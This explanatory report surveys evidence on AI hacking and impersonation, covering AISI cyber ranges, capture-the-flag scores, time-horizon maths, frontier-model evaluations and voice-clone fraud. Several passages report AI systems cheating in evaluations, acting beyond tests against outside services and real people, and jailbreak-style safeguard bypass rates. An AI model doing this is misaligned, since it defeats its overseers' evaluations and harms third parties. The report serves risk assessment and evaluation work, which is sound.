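# Can current AI systems hack computers or impersonate your relatives? What the public evidence shows

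## What the two claims mean and what counts as evidence

Current AI systems can hack computers and impersonate your relatives, within limits. The strongest can take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, and AI software can imitate a particular person closely enough for criminals to use it in fraud. The evidence is less complete on how often either happens outside tests and how much of it an ordinary user could do.

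The first half of that answer relies heavily on the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and reported the network result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). People who argue about these claims often mean different things by them. "AI can hack" may mean that a program found one flaw in one piece of software, or that it broke in from the open internet and reached a company's research files. "AI can impersonate your sister" may mean a ten-second clip that resembles her, or a phone call that ends with you sending money.

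### Models and agents

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text and code, and the best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model handles text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and researchers count tokens to state how much work they allowed a model in a test. On its own, a model only returns text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the product built on it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access.

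An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps towards a goal. The surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, gives the model the goal. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command based on that output, until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of tokens. A chatbot can describe how someone might look for a weakness in a website, while an agent can look for one itself, get an error message, and try something else. In Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, Dray Agha of the security company Huntress called this shift from chatbots to agents "the game-changer".

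A test result, including a failure, therefore applies only to the model with the scaffolding and token budget used in the test. AISI has found that raising the token budget changes both the measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

### An intrusion is a chain

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, plus whatever the intruder does there. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 15 tactical goals. Knowing five of these goals is enough to follow most stories about intrusions.

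The attacker starts with reconnaissance, gathering information about a target, much of it public. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), mentions LinkedIn and Facebook alongside standard tools for scanning networks.

The next step is initial access, or getting in. An attacker can do this with a stolen password or through an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Otherwise the attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, usually because it does not know about the flaw. Zero-days used to be scarce and expensive. In 2016 the NCSC put their price at hundreds of thousands of pounds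 and associated them with better-funded attackers, though it also noted that attackers generally try openly available tools first because those often work. An AI system that finds zero-days cheaply would therefore make them affordable to more attackers, but this would matter less to a company that still uses default passwords, since attackers may not need a zero-day to get in.

The first account an attacker controls tends to have few permissions, so the next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining higher-level ones. Attackers want an administrator's account because it lets them install tools and take control of other machines. Moving from one machine to another within the network is called lateral movement. Exfiltration, or stealing the data, comes near the end, although some attackers want to disrupt or destroy systems instead.

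Researchers test such attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can safely try a whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, The Last Ones, as a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones that ends with sensitive data leaving a protected database. Long chains are hard because the chances of failure at each step add up. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish all 32 steps on about 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish on about 72%. Real agents get second tries, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

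Many tests cover only part of the chain. A capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the player solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, may cover a single step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the ranges AISI used up to the spring of 2026, the attacker started with initial access.

### Impersonation has three parts

The first is likeness, which means sounding or writing like a particular person. A voice clone is synthetic speech made from a recording of someone to sound like them. Written imitation is based on the person's old messages or posts. Passing for a human is easier than passing for your brother, and listening studies differ in which of the two they test.

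Holding a conversation as someone else takes more than looking or sounding like them. The impersonator also has to reply without odd delays and know, or plausibly dodge, what the real person would know. A prerecorded clip cannot answer questions such as "Where are you?" or "Which hospital?" A human criminal can do the talking while software changes the voice, or a language model can compose the replies and a voice clone can speak them. These two cases support very different claims about AI, and news stories often fail to separate them.

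The last step is getting someone to act. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a fraud in which criminals used fake video of several people to trick staff into authorising a $25 million transfer. The case is good evidence that impersonation can get people to transfer money, but weaker evidence about the quality of the fakes, because staff may obey a poor likeness of a boss when the request seems routine.

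The same is true of impersonating relatives. In a distress scam (also called a grandparent or family emergency scam), the caller or writer poses as a relative or friend in an emergency, and the emergency itself does much to persuade the target. Caller-ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from a number that is not the caller's, can make the story more convincing. So a scam may succeed with a bad imitation, or fail despite an excellent one because the target hung up and called the real person. This report also uses two broader terms. Voice phishing is a fraudulent phone call meant to obtain money or information, and spear phishing is a fraudulent message written for one chosen recipient, using facts about them.

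Laboratory work on persuasion provides only indirect evidence about this last part. Bengio and colleagues review experiments in which AI systems changed people's views at least as well as non-expert humans did. In one, people's beliefs about trivia answers moved 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and 9 after talking to a person. The effect is real, but changing someone's belief about trivia is quite different from persuading a grandfather to read out his card number.

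### Questions to put to any claim

1. Was it a test or a real attack? In a test, researchers choose the target and its difficulty. In a real attack, nobody has checked that the target is beatable, and failure may bring the police. The border leaks a little: in July 2026, Live Science reports, an experimental OpenAI agent attacked outside services during an internal security test. In impersonation studies the gap is mostly one of expectation, since a volunteer whom researchers have asked to spot fakes listens differently from a parent at two in the morning.

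2. Were safeguards on or off? Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring by which a company stops its model from helping with harmful requests. Evaluators often switch them off to find out what the model can do at all, and the result then describes the model and not the product on sale. The difference can be large. OpenAI says its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve, on a set that OpenAI chose. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside its maker's control, an attacker can bypass the safeguards altogether.

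3. Was anyone defending? Software that automatically blocks suspicious programs is one kind of defence. A team that notices a strange login and disconnects the machine is another, and most published tests have no such team, so a clumsy, noisy agent pays nothing for the noise. On the phone, the defender may be you, or a bank clerk who holds the payment.

4. How much did a human do? Somebody picked the target, wrote the goal and supplied the tools, even in tests that researchers describe as autonomous. The word there means that nobody steered the agent between the instruction and the result. It does not mean the AI system decided to attack anyone, a confusion that Antonino Vaccaro of IESE Business School warned about in Live Science. Human help can also push the other way. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, AISI did not measure how much its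 tested models could add to a human attacker, and a person steering the agent might well have improved the results.

5. Could an ordinary user repeat it? This depends on whether the company sells the model to everyone or only to vetted customers, on the price of an attempt, on the skill needed to set it up, and on how many attempts failed. One success in ten is alarming to a defender. To a newcomer with a small budget it may be a reason to give up.

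### Four kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Controlled tests carry the most weight on the question of what AI can do, because researchers know which model they ran and with what tools and budget, and they can repeat the test and compare models over time. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

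Tests can score models too low or too high. AISI acknowledges that its token cap leads its tests to understate what models can do. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if nobody catches it. The bigger worry is probably whether the results hold outside the tests.

Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that tools for detecting deepfakes (synthetic media in the likeness of real people) did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual test sets. AISI states that its time-horizon results do not establish how well models would do against defended, real-world systems.

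The next kind of evidence is companies' reports on misuse of their models. When someone uses a company's model in a real attack, the company has the logs, so it can often tell which steps the model carried out and which the human did. Outsiders don't have the logs, so they can rarely check these reports. A company also sees only its own users' accounts, decides which cases to publish, and has a commercial interest in looking capable and vigilant. Bengio and colleagues, drawing partly on such reports, find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but they call its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain.

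Police and complaint statistics, such as the FBI's loss figures, are better at counting harm than at attributing it to AI. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but this covers attacks of every kind, with or without AI. The true share may be higher, because the survey includes only incidents that organisations identified and were willing to report. People who file fraud complaints usually have no way of knowing whether software produced the voice they heard.

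Victims' accounts rank last as evidence that AI was used, though they are often the best evidence about the fraud itself. Only the victim can describe what the caller knew, how quickly the caller demanded money, and why it seemed reasonable to pay. But when a frightened parent says "it was her voice," the parent could have heard a voice clone or a stranger sobbing over a bad phone line. A recording or an arrest can make an account much stronger evidence.

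This order depends on the question. Laboratory tests cannot establish how common AI-assisted scams are, so the statistics, though poor, have to be the main evidence for that.

### One headline, five questions

Suppose a headline reads "AI hacks company in five hours for $50," and the article describes a government laboratory's test on a simulated company. The laboratory had switched the safeguards off, and no security team was watching. Humans set the goal and built the scaffolding, then left the agent to work alone. The five hours and the $50 come from the fastest of a dozen successful runs, and a typical run took three times as long. A fair headline would still describe a remarkable result: "AI agent takes over unmonitored test network, usually within a day, with safeguards off."

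The invented example is realistic. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* took its headline figure from the fastest run, although the article gave the median as about 15 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a worse error in other coverage, which compared the model's five hours with the five months humans had supposedly needed to do the same task. The humans had spent those months building the network.

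Readers can also discount results too much. A dozen successes in a dozen runs is strong evidence of capability under the stated conditions, and the AI might have done more with a better scaffold or a larger budget. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

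## Tests on single hacking tasks and on real software

A capture-the-flag task is the easiest kind of hacking test to score, because the agent either retrieves the hidden text or it doesn't. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, at first by questioning them in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag tasks. By spring 2026 it had 95 such tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It sorts them into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. At the upper levels, an agent may have to attack a piece of cryptography, work out what disguised malware does, or write an exploit for a memory flaw, a bug that lets an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be out of reach.

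For the two upper levels, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives each model's average success rate over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. An average of 70% could come from a model that solves the same seven tasks in ten every time, or from one that solves each task on seven tries in ten. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker with time to try again, because it would eventually solve every task.

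No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. The Decoder notes that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error. AISI had first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and the 4.4-point difference between that model's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between it and GPT-5.5. The lower-level tasks are now too easy to distinguish the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and every leading model has solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026.

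Competitions give a rough idea of how this compares with people. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two 2025 hacking contests in which the research group Palisade Research entered AI agents. In the smaller one, with about 150 human teams, four AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, though the best humans kept pace. In the larger one, many of the 62 tasks involved attacking another machine over a network, which most of the agents had not been designed to do. The best agent solved 20 tasks and still beat about 90% of the human teams. Many teams in an open contest are amateurs, so these results are limited evidence of how the agents compare with professionals.

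### A twelve-hour task in ten minutes

One result from the GPT-5.5 tests that got a lot of attention came from a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without seeing the code its author wrote. Programmers write in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler turns that into instructions for the processor, usually dropping the names and comments that explained the code. A human analyst starts with thousands of bare instructions, guesses what one part does, tests the guess by running the program, and labels that part. In a capture-the-flag task, the analyst repeats this with other parts until they understand enough to extract the hidden text.

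Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved the task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, and that AISI said a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. That makes GPT-5.5 about 70 times as fast. Language models are very well suited to reading large amounts of dull code without getting tired or losing track, so I don't expect the same ratio on other kinds of hacking work.

<br>

A later test shows that the skill extends well beyond a single task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 reverse-engineering challenges made from 19 privately written programs that are unlikely to be in models' training data. Counting the best of four attempts at each challenge, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

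### How researchers work out a time horizon

A score of 71% is hard to interpret without seeing the tasks. The time horizon expresses such scores as the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people.

AISI starts with human times. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on every task, with at most 2.5 million tokens for each, and records how often the model succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and the analyst fits a smooth curve through the results. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is also what *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models that answer without first reasoning in writing, fits to each model:

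$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *a* reflects how capable the model is, and *b* sets how steeply its success rate falls each time *t* doubles. The time horizon is the *t* at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate.

An invented model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.7 has a curve that passes through 50% at 64 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes, so its horizon is about an hour or a quarter of an hour, depending on the success rate the analyst chooses. AISI's headline figures use 80%, while many published horizons use 50%, so it is easy to compare them by mistake.

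Horizons have grown exponentially, and there is a simple possible reason. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a derivation by Sinha and colleagues for a task made of *n* independent steps, where the model gets each step wrong with probability ε. To finish the whole task with probability *q*, the model can handle at most

$$n = \frac{\log q}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\log q}{\varepsilon}$$

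steps. With an error rate of 1% per step and a target of 80%, that is about 22 steps. If the error rate halves, it is about 44. So if a model's error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the length of task it can manage keeps doubling, even though each halving removes fewer mistakes than the one before. The formula leaves out second tries.

### From 16 minutes to two hours, or much more

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the 16-minute horizon, came out at the end of September 2025, about 14 months ago. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. At that rate, 14 months of progress would raise the horizon to about 54 minutes (16 × 2^(14/8)). By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would raise the horizon to a little over 2 hours (16 × 2^(14/4.7)).

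Both answers are too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends in the spring, and AISI did not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a forecast.

The faster estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 using the results of METR, a non-profit that measures horizons on software engineering. Lyptus Research's separate study of hacking, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These groups used much the same method, though, so any fault in it would affect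 all their estimates.

The human times may be wrong. If experts had overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same because every model's figure would be off by the same factor. If they overestimated mainly the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. This is a real possibility because AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

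A subtler problem is that a task that takes a person ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as hard for an AI system, and the added difficulty may vary along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If hacking tasks behave similarly, models would have needed fairly little improvement to get from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to half an hour, and progress beyond that would be more impressive.

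A model's horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When *Think Fast* calculated a horizon separately for each set of tasks, most results were within about a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, and sets with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons. *Think Fast* takes this as support for using a single number. But a factor of ten is the difference between one hour and ten, so a horizon is better for comparing models on the same tasks than for predicting whether a model can do a particular job.

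### Why the newest models ran off the scale

To estimate the task length at which a model starts to fail, AISI needs to see it fail some tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. These results would look the same whether a model's reliability began to drop at 15 hours or at 150. AISI can still plot a point, but the upper end of the point's uncertainty range is very large.

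METR's software tests have a similar ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study that extends METR's trend, follows METR's rule of excluding any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours.

Without the token cap, AISI says, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps old and new models comparable. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, The Decoder reports. In AISI's December test on a simulated company network, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap, according to Help Net Security. Published horizons are therefore based on fairly small token budgets, and a determined attacker can pay for a larger one.

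Other testers have run out of difficult tasks too. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set and another older test because its models were getting nearly perfect scores on them. One replacement, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and the code that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

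OpenAI does not fully trust that score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. Recalling known flaws is useful to an attacker, but it makes the result partly a test of memory. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days without being asked to look for them, which it could not have done from memory.

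Astra also seems less prone to cheating than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an OpenAI test designed to elicit forbidden shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried one in 56% of runs, while Astra tried none.

Even an honest high score on hacking puzzles doesn't show that a model can hack real systems, because somebody has put a flaw in each puzzle to be found. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that his company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He still thought the field was very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

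### Real software with no planted flaws

Irregular, a security laboratory that tests models for AI companies and governments, built FrontierCyber to deal with this. It gives the agent current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, and the testers can verify whether the agent has reached it. Nobody has planted a flaw or planned a route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

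| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol's scores barely differed between the first three levels. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, so even specialists seem not to be very good at predicting what an AI system will find hard. Irregular's prediction did hold for the elite level, but that level has only seven challenges.

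Several of the solved challenges were zero-days, though some goals can be reached with a known flaw in a realistic set-up. In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a memory flaw and wrote an exploit that let someone with network access run commands on the server. The exploit worked on several release lines, including the newest. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Astra also took over part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines malicious code from a web page. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would need a second flaw to get through that barrier.

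Irregular ran two other sets of tests. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan an operation, carry it out and recover when something fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. It had perfect average scores in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it averaged only 52% in evasion, essentially the same as Sol's 51%. Weakness in evasion could matter a good deal in a real attack, where somebody may be watching.

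Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists did see such an attack. According to OpenAI, they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the machine), along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The specialists monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

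After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The specialists then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

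The two sets of results may differ because of resources, since Irregular worked without public internet access and OpenAI's runs were long and used many agents at once. The targets were different too. OpenAI has withheld the product names while the makers prepare fixes, which is sensible but means outsiders can't yet check the claim. Based on this evidence, OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. One way to qualify is to find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

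### What Mythos Preview found

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, did similar things before Astra. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* gives the main finding, which was that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that Anthropic gave a small group of large technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale, so that they could look for flaws in their own products first.

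AI tools have a history of reporting flaws that turn out to be false alarms, so someone has to confirm each report. The most direct way is with a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something it should not be able to do. The people who maintain the software then decide how serious the flaw is, and it usually gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

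Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted these entries for 21 notable organisations. In April, the number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level. In May, it was 262% above that level, or more than triple.

### Was it overhyped?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, wrote its review because people disagreed sharply about Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores and that no catastrophe had followed its release. Epoch's answer depends on the difference between finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, which news reports tend to treat as one skill.

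The evidence for a big leap is strongest on exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two looked equal to many people because some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on some tests were too close to the maximum to show a difference. The earlier version probably explains the near tie on AISI's expert tasks, since AISI later received a newer version that did better. A later update, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also a very large leap over the earlier trend, which makes it harder to dismiss the Mythos result as one company's marketing.

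The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. CVE entries spiked at the same time as spending, which rose because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Companies that search much harder will find more flaws even with an old tool. AISLE, a start-up, says that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier once someone has shown that it exists.

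Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer library that is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch interprets this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at the job. Curl may also have had few vulnerabilities left to find, which would make it a poor test for comparing tools.

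The companies in Glasswing were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, though the model did not find entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and raised relatively few false alarms. These companies are not neutral, because they had early access to a scarce product and some sell security services. But unlike most commentators, they could test it on their own code.

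Epoch concludes that the improvement in writing exploits was large and the improvement in finding flaws was uncertain. That seems right, but the uncertainty is still a reason for concern. If older models could already find many of these flaws, that ability is more widespread than the attention to one restricted model would suggest. The scarce skill was turning a flaw into a working attack, and the tests show the clearest progress there.

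### The same skill in defenders' hands

Programs that find flaws can help attackers, but owners can also run them on their own systems first. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted (77%) and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the semi-final a year earlier, contestants found 37%.

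In a test closer to everyday work, AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three methods: a coding agent read the source code and reported problems, an agent explored the running system on its own, and a security researcher steered the model and approved each action.

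Having the model read the code took the least effort to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but many of them were exaggerated or wrong. Some reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere that the model had not checked. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this approach took the most human time.

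The other two approaches both found a serious problem that nobody had noticed. An ordinary user could chain five steps together to reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the problem.

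The exercise also tested whether alert systems would detect the agents. A basic commercial system flagged none of their actions as security events. A more advanced one detected some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

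## Tests in which AI attacks a whole network

The player in a capture-the-flag task knows that there is an exploitable flaw and roughly where to look, but an intruder in a company network doesn't. Most of the machines won't help the intruder, and the others may be useful only in combination. For example, a password in a file on one machine might open an account on a second, which can reach a third that the intruder couldn't see at the start. An agent has to notice the password, keep track of it for hours and work out what it opens. It also needs different skills at different points, and being good at reverse engineering isn't enough if it forgets which machines it controls.

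AISI moved from puzzles to cyber ranges because, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI's experts arrange the vulnerabilities in a range so that each step makes the next one possible. Because they know the steps, they can give partial credit. An agent that stalls halfway through a 32-step attack scores 16, so AISI can measure progress long before any model completes the attack.

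### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a small corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14 hours, so the estimate is rough.

That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run, with a larger token budget, completed 22 of the 32 steps. The paper equates those 22 steps to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. The last ten steps would therefore take an expert about three times as long on average, so a step count overstates how close a stalled agent was to finishing.

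In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 under the same limit of 100 million tokens. Most of that advantage came from the three runs that got through the difficult later part. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10.

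### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than The Last Ones. In the AISI paper, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-style part of the network. When an agent fails partway through a long chain, the failure is very weak evidence about how it would do on the steps it never reached. The newer checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

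### What a larger token budget buys

The AISI paper also measured how results change with the token budget. The average number of steps completed rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

*a* and *b* are constants for a given model on a given range. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, *b*. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million, so its *b* was about 6. Doubling the number of tokens would add a little under two steps.

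The paper reports gains of up to 59% between those two budgets, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only the money to let the agent keep working. But every further six steps would cost ten times as much as the previous six.

Switching to a better model is usually a cheaper way to get further than using more tokens. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about eight more steps than GPT-4o, a model from 18 months earlier. AISI also finds that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. It expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so the model's April and May results understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could achieve with it.

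### Zero Energy

The designers of both early ranges planted a route through them. AISI built Zero Energy without planting one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

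The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Like many companies, it uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. The company has three separate Active Directory installations, known as forests: one for the corporate side, one for managing the network and one for research and development. This separation limits the damage from a break-in, because an administrator in the corporate forest does not automatically control the research forest.

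Help Net Security lists the other main defences. Users log in through a single sign-on system. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their credentials off ordinary machines where an intruder might find them. The machines sign or encrypt traffic between them, so an intruder cannot easily alter or read it. Endpoint protection software on each machine automatically blocks programs that look malicious.

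Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove it had succeeded, it had to produce the password hash of the main administrator account there. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password. An intruder can often log in with this kind of hash without knowing the password.

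AISI gave the models this goal and no hints. It disabled internet access throughout and monitored the agents to keep them inside the range. It had good reason to be careful, because it had disclosed earlier in the year that agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

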